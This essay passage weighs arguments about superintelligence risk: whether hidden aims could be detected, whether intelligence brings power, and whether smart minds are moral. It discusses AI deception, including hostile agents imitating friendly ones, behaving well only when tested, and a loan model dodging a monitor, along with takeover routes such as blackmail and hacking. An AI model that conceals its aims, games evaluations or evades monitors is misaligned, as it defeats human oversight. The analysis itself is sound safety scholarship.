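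### Aims that the weaker party cannot conceive

Harris also says that humans care about things that dogs "cannot possibly conceive", which suggests another way a gap in intelligence could hide aims. A dog watching someone write a doctoral thesis could never identify that person's aim, because dogs have no concept of a thesis. A superintelligence might likewise have aims that we lack the concepts to understand. Nobody can give an example, since anyone who could describe such an aim would have the concepts.

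Humans may be better able than dogs to understand a superior intelligence's aims, because humans can learn new concepts from explanations. Someone from the 11th century had no concept of a microchip factory, but a patient teacher could have explained why people might want one. It is an open question whether some aims would remain beyond us after any amount of teaching, and comparisons with dogs can't settle it, because dogs can't learn from explanations.

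The answer also depends on how much the weaker party needs to know. A dog doesn't have to understand a thesis to find out whether the person writing it is kind to dogs. Likewise, people could know whether a superintelligence left them room to live without understanding its ultimate aims. But such coarse knowledge may not be enough. In the story of the virus, a dog that correctly judged its owner to be kind could not have anticipated the exception.

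Harris also imagines ten people in a room who are no smarter than we are but think a million times faster, and whom we talk to once every two weeks. He says they would make 20,000 years of progress between conversations, though the right figure is about 38,000. By then we would probably have little idea of what they wanted. But the same would be true of an isolated human society after 38,000 ordinary years. The fast thinkers' aims would be strange to us because of everything that had happened to them since we last spoke, so the example works only if those aims change over time.

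### Behaviour that fits more than one aim

Perhaps the trouble is that behaviour never fully reveals an aim. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known account of how people connect the two. He describes someone playing against a chess computer too complicated to predict from its program or circuits. The player's best hope is to treat it as rational, which means assuming it has certain goals and information and asking what the most sensible move would be. Dennett notes that this may fail if the player is "not so good as the computer is at generating an optimal move", a problem also known as Vingean uncertainty.

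The same method can work backwards, from behaviour to goals. Dennett imagines travellers who land on a distant planet and find creatures very different from themselves. If the creatures evolved by natural selection, the travellers can assume that the creatures mostly act in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can then work out what the creatures need, perceive and want. But they have to work out beliefs and desires together, because a creature that walks past a pool of water may not be thirsty, or may not know the water is there. Dennett accepts this circularity, and relies on the needs of survival and the assumption of good design to limit it.

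Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out what happens without an assumption about rationality. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. If π stands for everything the agent would do in every situation, then

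p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π completely and wants to find the reward function R. Every possible R fits, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

When somebody plays excellent chess, we would normally say that they want to win and are good at it. But they might want to lose and be so bad at losing that they always choose the strongest move. In symbols, a planner p turns a reward R into moves. A planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, makes the same moves when given −R. The player might also want nothing and make each move by reflex.

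Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these alternatives, silly as they sound. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Adding two minus signs makes a program hardly any longer, and the explanation by reflex is probably shorter than the sensible explanation, because it needs no account of the player's wishes and weaknesses. To reach the sensible explanation, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about how rational the agent is and what it is likely to want. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share many such assumptions.

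Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict every move without knowing the aim, which is nearly the reverse of Deep Blue's programmers, who knew its aim but couldn't predict its moves. The difficulty has nothing to do with a gap in intelligence. In their paper the observer is an AI trying to learn what humans want, and they say that present methods would fail at this "no matter how powerful they become". W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson had reached a related conclusion about ordinary people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, they held that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what somebody else means and believes. If this were enough to hide aims, our neighbours' aims would be hidden from us too.

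In practice people assume that others are reasonably competent, and a large gap in intelligence may even make this assumption easier to apply. An agent that is efficient relative to its observers makes no mistakes that they can see, so they have fewer oddities to explain away. But observers who assume competence may still be unable to predict what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result. It knows exactly how both turn out for the patients it has seen. Now doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper describes two models of the world that both fit everything that has happened so far. In one, the first treatment works for 20 per cent of the new patients and the second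 for 80 per cent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. Nobody can tell from the AI's past choices which model it is using, so nobody can predict which treatment it will choose. The observers know what the AI wants, and it is no more intelligent than they are, but they don't know what it believes.

### Deliberate concealment

An agent whose aims would alarm its observers has a reason to pretend to have different ones. If it is much more intelligent than they are, it may be very good at this. Some invented numbers show how much depends on its skill.

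Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent has a hostile aim. A friendly agent behaves well in 95 per cent of your observations, since even friendly agents make mistakes. A clumsy hostile agent behaves well in only 60 per cent of them. You make ten observations, each independent of the others, and the agent behaves well every time. Bayes's rule, which tells you how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives

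0.1 × 0.60¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.60¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.001.

The chance that the agent is hostile has fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Suppose instead that the hostile agent imitates a friendly one perfectly, so that it also behaves well in 95 per cent of observations. The evidence then fits both possibilities equally well, and the chance stays at 10 per cent however many observations are made. The table gives the results for other degrees of skill at imitation.

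| How often a hostile agent would behave well | Chance that the agent is hostile after ten good observations |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 100% | 16% |

In the last row, the hostile agent is so careful that it behaves better than a friendly one, so a spotless record slightly raises the chance that the agent is hostile. The 90 per cent row is more encouraging than it looks, because more observations help distinguish an imperfect imitator from a friendly agent. If 95 out of a hundred observations were good, the chance that the agent is hostile would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

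A clever agent needn't be equally careful all the time, though. An embezzler can be honest for years, until someone gives him the authority to sign cheques. An agent that can tell when people are testing it has to behave well only then. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when an agent knows it is being evaluated and the evaluators can observe it only for a limited time, its behaviour may not be enough to identify its objectives.

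The gap in intelligence matters most for concealment, but concealment also depends on the tests an agent faces and whether it has a reason to hide its aims. An imitator only has to be good enough to pass those tests, and a person of ordinary intelligence can pass a careless interview. Better tests would make concealment harder, while greater intelligence would make it easier. A friendly superintelligence would usually have no reason to hide its aims, and could use its intelligence to explain itself clearly, as good teachers do with children. But a hostile one could offer the same explanation, and we might not be able to tell the two apart.

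Observers can try to learn a machine's aims by looking inside it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with the philosophical problem of interpreting a stranger from scratch. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the stranger. AI researchers are closer to Lewis's interpreter, since they can read every number in a system. This access may matter because an agent that imitates good behaviour perfectly might still differ on the inside from a sincere one.

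But reading a system's numbers is much easier than reading its aims. Chalmers points out that a researcher who found the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system wouldn't know whether it represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete thought might be a goal, a belief or something the system was only supposing. He would like researchers to build tools that record all of a system's important beliefs and goals as they change, which he describes as a long-term project. A less intelligent party won't necessarily fail at this, just as a brain surgeon doesn't have to be cleverer than the patient, but more capable systems may still be harder to read.

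### Hidden aims without a gap

Aims can be hard to identify even in systems that are not very intelligent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its written summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been trying to hide something from the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, but they think finding out would require further investigation.

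They also compare language models with animals. Biologists know roughly what drives an animal, because it has to eat, avoid predators and reproduce, the same needs that Dennett's travellers relied on. Language models have no comparable needs. They will also play almost any character on request, so a model that lies in an experiment may only be playing a liar. As a result, it can be harder to identify the aims of a mediocre language model than those of a chimpanzee, even though the model is not more intelligent than people in the sense that the hidden-aims claim requires.

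Developers typically monitor an AI system by having another one review its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. This might be because the systems are becoming more capable, which would give some support to the claim that a gap in intelligence hides the other party's aims. That support would be limited, because a system of any intelligence could be hard to monitor if it left no readable record of its reasoning.

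### What the stronger party can see

The stronger party may read the weaker one easily, even though the weaker party struggles to read it. Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go by assuming that it sees both, wants the cheese and wants to avoid the cat. The mouse cannot understand the person watching it nearly as well.

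A more intelligent party can still misread a less intelligent one's aims. Smith and colleagues mention a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once its owner lets it out. The owner is far more intelligent than the dog and still gets fooled. The dog may not be planning to deceive, since it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To test this, Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to a superintelligence that watches people. It could start by assuming that people are mostly honest about what they want, but that is itself a normative assumption, and it would sometimes mislead the superintelligence.

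If a superintelligence did read people well, it would know which behaviour reassured them, so a hostile one could hide its aims more easily. But a friendly one would need the same insight to help them. Similarly, an owner who knows that a dog fears the vet can use this knowledge to trap the dog or to calm it.

### From hidden aims to danger

In the calculation above, a perfect imitator left the chance of hostility at the 10 per cent I chose at the start, which wasn't based on anything the agent had done.

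If a superintelligence could hide its aims perfectly, its good behaviour would not bring the sceptics and the concerned closer together. Whether someone initially put the chance of danger at 0.1 per cent or 60 per cent, their estimate would stay the same.

So not knowing an agent's aims is not evidence that they are bad. Harris adds the premise that there must be "more ways to build this unaligned than aligned", meaning that most possible superhuman minds would have aims at odds with human well-being. That is a claim about which aims are likely, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone can see a particular machine's aims.

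Harris also borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which beings from another part of the galaxy send Earth a message that they will arrive in 50 years. We would know nothing about what they wanted, and Harris is surely right that we would think of little besides their arrival. But the message would give us no reason to think them hostile rather than kind. It would alarm us because they were evidently powerful and we already thought that powerful strangers are sometimes hostile.

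Hidden aims make things worse for someone who already thinks hostility is a real possibility. Ten observations of the clumsy agent were enough to reduce a 10 per cent risk to almost nothing, and if it had misbehaved repeatedly, its owners could have switched it off before giving it any power. Watching the perfect imitator neither lowers the risk nor reveals a reason to switch it off, so its owners would have to decide whether to trust it while the risk was still 10 per cent.

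## Whether greater intelligence brings power

A machine with hostile aims would be much less dangerous if it could do little to achieve them. The argument for concern therefore needs premise 4, that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to win a conflict with people. Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes even when others resist.

Whether intelligence brings power depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, podcast host Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence to somebody as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel admits that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and adds that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent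 person who ever lived.

If intelligence means success at reaching goals, it is linked to power by definition, so the link gives a sceptic no reason to worry. Nobody could call a new machine superintelligent in this sense until it had shown that it could achieve its goals. If intelligence means skill at abstract reasoning, people can measure it without looking at who succeeds, but then somebody has to show that it leads to power. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

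Patel's original definition works better if it accounts for what an agent starts with. Stalin had the Soviet state, so we would learn more about his intelligence by asking what other people would have done with the same party, army and police. The dispute is then about how large a disadvantage in money, numbers or allies a given lead in intelligence can make up for.

Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But companies mostly make their AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that this makes the systems much better at gaining power.

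### Why the cleverest people do not rule

Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. A president can send an army abroad because millions of people regard his government as legitimate, and the army would not obey the same order from a more intelligent person who held no office.

According to figures Grace collected in 2022, people with an IQ of 130 (about one person in 44) earned very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians were only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, was not a major force in the world.

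The income figures show that ordinary differences in intelligence, among people with similar bodies and the same legal rights, make a modest difference to income, but they can't show what a far larger difference would do. If they continued in a straight line, someone with an IQ of 1,000 would earn between $180,000 and $555,000 a year more than the average person, far too little to take over the world. But IQ scores can't be extended in this way, because they only rank people against one another.

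Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to mean much. She looks at chess, where a lead of 400 points on the Elo rating scale means an expected score of about 91 per cent. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart. By the rough guesses she found, an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points better than a player who moves at random. So the human range is wide, at least in chess, yet in most of life the people at the top of the range don't rule those at the bottom.

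The benefits of intelligence also tend to go to other people. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many inventors like him and acquired an empire. AI systems might be in Trevithick's position. Grace points out that their owners would probably keep the proceeds of their work, and that people might not let AI systems own property, vote or hold office. AI systems would also be hard to trust, since nobody can be sure what they want. An employer might reasonably prefer a person with good software to a slightly more capable machine that could be working against the company.

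In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus emphasizes how hard people are to handle. A machine without a body would have to persuade, bribe or blackmail humans into acting for it. Elkus compares it to Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely in secret and relied on informants, spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans face what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called "friction", the many ways in which the world frustrates a plan. He would rather read a black comedy in which hucksters cheat the machine and ageing residents block its attempts to acquire property.

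This is a good objection to stories in which every bribe works. But Putin's mistakes didn't prevent him from waging a long and destructive war, so a planner can meet a lot of friction and still do enormous harm. Elkus's examples of people outwitting machines are also weaker than they look. He mentions Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded to push up the prices that an algorithm set, but the algorithm was much less intelligent than the drivers. Elkus himself says that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover stories.

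### Limits that apply to any mind

Thinking is only part of most work. Suppose it takes up a fraction f of the time a project needs, and somebody makes the thinking k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / k).

If a new drug needs four years of thinking and six years of laboratory work and trials, instant thinking would only cut the total from ten years to six. Grace expects something like this in medicine, and much faster progress where thinking is the main bottleneck. The drug calculation leaves out that a better chemist might choose the right molecule to begin with and need fewer trials.

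Some things are also unpredictable no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. Small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days of useful forecasts, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. People and crowds may be similarly hard to predict, which would make them harder to manipulate. But people can prepare for weather they can't forecast, for example by building roofs. Similarly, a planner who doesn't know how a crowd will react can prepare for several reactions, and a more intelligent planner could presumably prepare for more.

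Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, emphasise that AI depends on humans to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. They expect a superintelligence to recognise this and preserve humanity, which would be as necessary to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. Automating the whole supply chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. But this protection lasts only as long as the dependence, and companies have commercial reasons to automate whatever they can. Depending on others also doesn't guarantee treating them well, since farmers depend on their cattle and still slaughter them.

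### Other species and the conquistadors

Many people who think intelligence brings power point to our own species. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends mostly on what humans do. If we have this power because of our intelligence, something more intelligent could take it from us.

Grace replies that elephants don't rule gnats. Richards and colleagues cite the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. Many of those species were probably more intelligent than plants. This weakens the idea that intelligence decides which species survive, but it also suggests that a machine might not need to be superintelligent to wipe out creatures smarter than itself.

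Grace's more important objection is that humans owe their power to accumulated culture. Without it, she writes, human-level intelligence gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he inherits the discoveries of everyone who lived between them.

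The objection changes the argument but doesn't refute it. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, but their discoveries don't build up as ours do, so humans presumably have some mental trait that made our culture possible and that elephants and gnats both lack. A machine also wouldn't start where Alice did, since it could read most of what people have written. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with one another.

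Her objection does undermine the idea that a single machine, somewhat smarter than any person, would soon have better weapons than the rest of the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. A machine twice as clever as von Neumann might have shortened the project considerably, but it probably wouldn't have replaced the other workers.

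The conquest of the Americas looks like a closer parallel, because both sides were human and both had culture. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. The Spaniards had steel, horses and ships, and European diseases killed huge numbers of their opponents, so these victories don't show that the Spaniards were more intelligent. The conquests are evidence that better equipment can beat superior numbers, and they are relevant to superintelligence only if a superintelligence could get better equipment.

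Cortés's conquest of Mexico counts against the sceptical argument that a superior intelligence could not gain power without legitimate authority or people's trust. He had neither, but tens of thousands of local people fought on his side because they hated the Aztecs more. An untrusted outsider can find allies wherever people are already divided. But we remember Cortés because he won. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men with similar weapons into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have reached Mexico.

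### Numbers instead of brilliance

In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems about as capable as a skilled human working remotely, and asks how many of them there would be. His argument doesn't depend on the machines having superior insight.

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it does. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system will take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy will take 10¹⁴ a second. The amount of computing that went into training could then run copies for

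10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one, and would equal between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more computers. The result depends on the ratio between Karnofsky's two assumptions, so if running a copy took a hundred times as much computing, there would be 3 million copies.

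Karnofsky supposes that AI systems all try to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and leaves the reason for later. He suggests that they could pay or blackmail human allies into renting property for them, make money by trading, and break into other computers. People might try to switch off the machines, but would first have to find them. He compares the situation to a hostile population of skilled humans on another planet who can reach us only through the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about such a population.

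Copies also avoid part of the problem of trust. A reader replying to Patel points out that human physicists and politicians have different abilities, and somebody has to bring them together. Thousands of nearly identical AI systems might have both sets of abilities and already want the same thing. They would still need outsiders for some purposes, but they could be a large organisation from the start.

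The argument is strongest against people who think that intelligence is overrated, because it relies on the number and speed of the copies rather than their brilliance. It is weakest in assuming that the copies would cooperate against their owners, since three hundred million copies that do what their owners ask are a workforce. Grace adds that whether AI systems could take over depends on how much of the world's thinking they do, and how much of that thinking they direct at gaining power. If their total ability were slightly greater than von Neumann's, they probably couldn't take over, but with the ability of a million human civilisations they probably could.

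She also notes that we already live with organisations far more capable than any individual. Corporations seek power, and their goals differ from humanity's. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to exterminate us. One explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to carry out a plan. Karnofsky's copies would not need human employees for their thinking, so that restraint would be weaker.

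### How much better a forecaster could be

Most of these arguments depend on how far it is possible to exceed human performance. Scott Alexander tried to estimate this for predictions of world events in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. AI forecasters had come close to the best humans by then. On his scale, an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35, and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, scores between 40 and 50.

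Nobody knows how accurate forecasts can get, so Alexander supposes that the best possible AI would beat the best humans by the same margin as in a known comparison. He uses three comparisons, which he calls anchors. The first is from a 2010 study of sports results and film takings, in which prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent. The other two are Samotsvety's lead over ordinary professionals and the lead of chess programs over grandmasters. He converts each anchor into the average probability that such an AI would give to events that do happen, when a good prediction market puts them at 50 per cent.

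| Improvement used as the anchor | Best possible score | Average forecast for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| From statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From grandmasters to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

A move from 50 to 54 per cent sounds trivial, but it is an average over many questions. Consider a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate, so that events it calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. Let p stand for its forecasts on questions that the market puts at 50 per cent, and suppose that p also averages 50 per cent. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then

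E(p²) / E(p) = 0.5 + 2 Var(p).

If the market gives each event a 50 per cent chance, and a well-calibrated forecaster gives an average probability of 54 per cent to the outcomes that occur, the forecaster's probabilities typically differ from the market's by about 14 percentage points. If the average is 62 per cent, they differ by about 24 points. A gambler with the smaller advantage who made a hundred unrelated bets at even odds, always staking the share of their money that makes it grow fastest, would typically end up with about fifty times what they started with. In practice, other people would stop betting against them long before that.

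The anchors are weak evidence, as Alexander admits. An advance in one field may not be as large as an advance in another. Some of his conversions are rough estimates, made with increasing help from AI, and part of Samotsvety's score comes from a web page that he describes as something of an advertisement. Sport is also a poor guide to politics, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep their games hard to predict. The Brier score, often used to grade forecasters, is the average squared error of their probabilities. In the sports study, the markets scored 0.04 better than guessing 50 per cent every time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, professionals score 0.13 better than guessing.

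Alexander's estimate leaves out three advantages. An agent with power can make its own predictions come true, and Alexander adds that a better forecaster would probably be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

### What a chess handicap measures

Handicap games in chess let people measure how much ability can make up for a lack of resources. The stronger side starts without some of its pieces. If the two sides then score equally, the stronger side's extra skill is worth as much as the missing pieces.

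Alexander puts the lead of chess programs at 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. Games against Leela, a program with versions trained specially for handicap play, suggest that no single figure describes this lead. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Leela started without a knight and won 14 to 2 at blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. It won 9.5 to 4.5 without a rook. Without its queen, the most powerful piece, it drew a match at bullet, which is even faster than blitz.

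People do much better against a chess engine when they have time to think. According to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a forum thread, Benjamin won two slow games, lost one and drew five against the engine Leela, which started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that strong club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, against Leela, which played quickly and usually started without a rook. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook games, drew eight and lost five, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. In blitz games with the same handicap, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its results correspond to a rating of 2909. The extra thinking time was therefore worth about 600 Elo points to the human players.

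The same article values a knight at about three pawns, a rook at about four and a queen at about eight. It estimates that a strong grandmaster would score about half in slow games if Leela played without a knight. That estimate fits Alexander's figure, but the blitz results would give a much higher one. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the program gave up its queen for one knight, and the first strong player to beat it over a series of blitz games would win $300. Masters and grandmasters played hundreds of games before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's top blitz players, won the prize 20 to 14. Beating Leela generally took more than 70 moves.

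A perfect player who began a knight ahead would never lose. A grandmaster who loses from that position has made mistakes worth at least a knight, and how many he makes depends on the opponent. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, explains that in handicap games playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. The chess program Leela will give away pawns as well to keep the position confusing. The handicap a program can overcome therefore reflects both how well it plays chess and how well it exploits human weaknesses at a given speed of play.

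A game in which the chess program starts with fewer pieces is closer to the situation that worries people than an ordinary game, since a hostile AI would also start with fewer resources and rely on human mistakes. But the human players had no chess programs to help them. With a program's help and an extra knight, almost any of them could have won. Grace likewise argues that we should compare AI in general with people who have the best available tools. Her comparison is reassuring only if those tools work for the people using them, as a chess program always does.

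### Where machines have gone furthest

Greater ability has recently achieved the most in mathematics. The machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis was one of many results in 2026. OpenAI released 706 on a single day in October, according to Williams. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

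Most of the obstacles that sceptics mention don't apply to mathematics. A proof doesn't need a laboratory, allies or a trusted author, because a computer can check it in private. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without being able to read it, but a politician whose speeches nobody could follow would have no comparable way to win people over.

Grace also noticed in 2022 that mathematics differs from work in which a hundred thousand people can build something none of them could build alone. If no mathematician can solve a problem, humanity can't solve it. So the first machine to solve it will have surpassed everyone, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. The proofs of 2026 may therefore make machines look further ahead than they are. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that the Riemann proof seems to have required the expertise of the human who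 guided it.

Even in mathematics, more intelligence eventually stops helping. The time a computer needs to multiply two n × n grids of numbers grows roughly as n to some power, and mathematicians have tried since the 1960s to find the lowest possible exponent. The method taught in schools gives 3. In October OpenAI found a method that gives 9/4, and in November it proved that no method can do better, so no amount of further intelligence will lower the exponent. Finding the proof took extraordinary ability. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP, perhaps the most famous open question in computer science.

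The return on intelligence thus varies a lot between domains, and can vary within one, as it does between fast and slow chess. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Premise 4 depends on which domains would decide a conflict. A hostile machine could choose to attack where intelligence helps most. Breaking into computers, for example, takes a lot of thought but little permission from anyone, and the attacker can often test its methods in private first. But to survive afterwards, the machine would also need electricity, spare parts and somebody or something to do the repairs. A sceptic can believe that a superintelligence could break into any computer and still expect it to lose if the people who run the power stations could refuse to work for it.

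## What aims a superior intelligence would have

Some sceptics agree with worried people about how powerful a superintelligence would be, but feel safe because they don't expect it to want anything terrible. They are the main counterexample to the claim that sceptics feel safe because they underestimate superintelligence. Someone who thinks that intelligence makes minds good would worry less if they came to expect a superintelligence to be more intelligent.

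Others doubt that anyone has given them a reason to expect bad aims. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would not automatically be nice. A reply published by Econlib (2016) called this a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or species is automatically nice, and certainly not humanity. The writer thought Yudkowsky's conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, and found that premise plausible.

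### Meeting a stranger at night

Suppose a threatening-looking man comes towards you as you walk home late at night. You would probably be relieved to learn that he was a professor of chemistry, which suggests that intelligence makes strangers safer.

The intuition depends on not knowing what the man wants. If you knew that he meant to kill you, you would certainly hope he was stupid, because a stupid killer is easier to escape. Intelligence may make a hostile aim less likely, but it also makes a hostile person more dangerous. The harm you should expect is

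P(hostile) × harm if hostile.

If a dull stranger has a 10 per cent chance of attacking and would do one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 units. If a clever stranger has a 2 per cent chance of attacking and would do three units, the expected harm is 0.06, so the clever one is safer to meet. But a superintelligence that could kill everybody would do billions of times as much harm as a man who kills one person, so it would have to be billions of times less likely to be hostile to be as safe as he is.

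People may not agree that smarter humans are safer. In a comment on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 2026 post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one reader suspects that most people would instead say smarter humans are more ruthless. The reader sees only a vague tendency for smarter people to be nicer, and thinks it takes a privileged life to believe that minds are nice by default.

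The psychologists Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, found that people connect intelligence with both goodness and danger, at least in machines. In two pilot studies, participants read either an optimistic or a pessimistic account of how intelligent AI would become. Those who read the optimistic account rated future AI as more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Myers and Everett also cite an earlier study in which people associated superhuman mental ability with immorality in humans who had gained it through brain technology.

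The behaviour of clever people would be better evidence than these opinions about clever minds. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Dung mentions the physicist Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. But the Nazis drove many of Germany's best scientists out of the country for being Jewish, so those scientists never had the chance to support them. And the leading Nazis tried at Nuremberg all scored above average on an IQ test given by a prison psychologist.

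Even a strong link between intelligence and goodness in humans would be weak evidence about other kinds of mind. Clever people have the same social instincts as everybody else. They grew up in somebody's care, and they need other people for food, company and protection. A clever man may avoid mugging strangers because he can foresee prison and has better ways to earn money. A machine that could not be lonely or go to prison and did not need a salary would lack these reasons to behave well.

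### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Some philosophers have an argument for the optimistic view that doesn't depend on human examples. Dung discusses a version by the mathematician Olle Häggström, which has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. A superintelligence could discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

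If there are moral facts (realism), and judging an act to be right motivates whoever makes the judgement to do it (internalism), it seems to follow that a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

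Dung replies that internalism is a claim about which judgements count as moral. A professor of ethics, for example, might give excellent advice but never feel any motivation to follow it. An internalist doesn't deny that such a person could exist, only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do anything. A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. Internalists could say that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, but it would be just as dangerous.

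The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could be very skilled at these and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

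Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have terrible aims, so its intelligence alone would not make it safe. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible. It gives no reason to be afraid because it does not show that terrible aims are likely.

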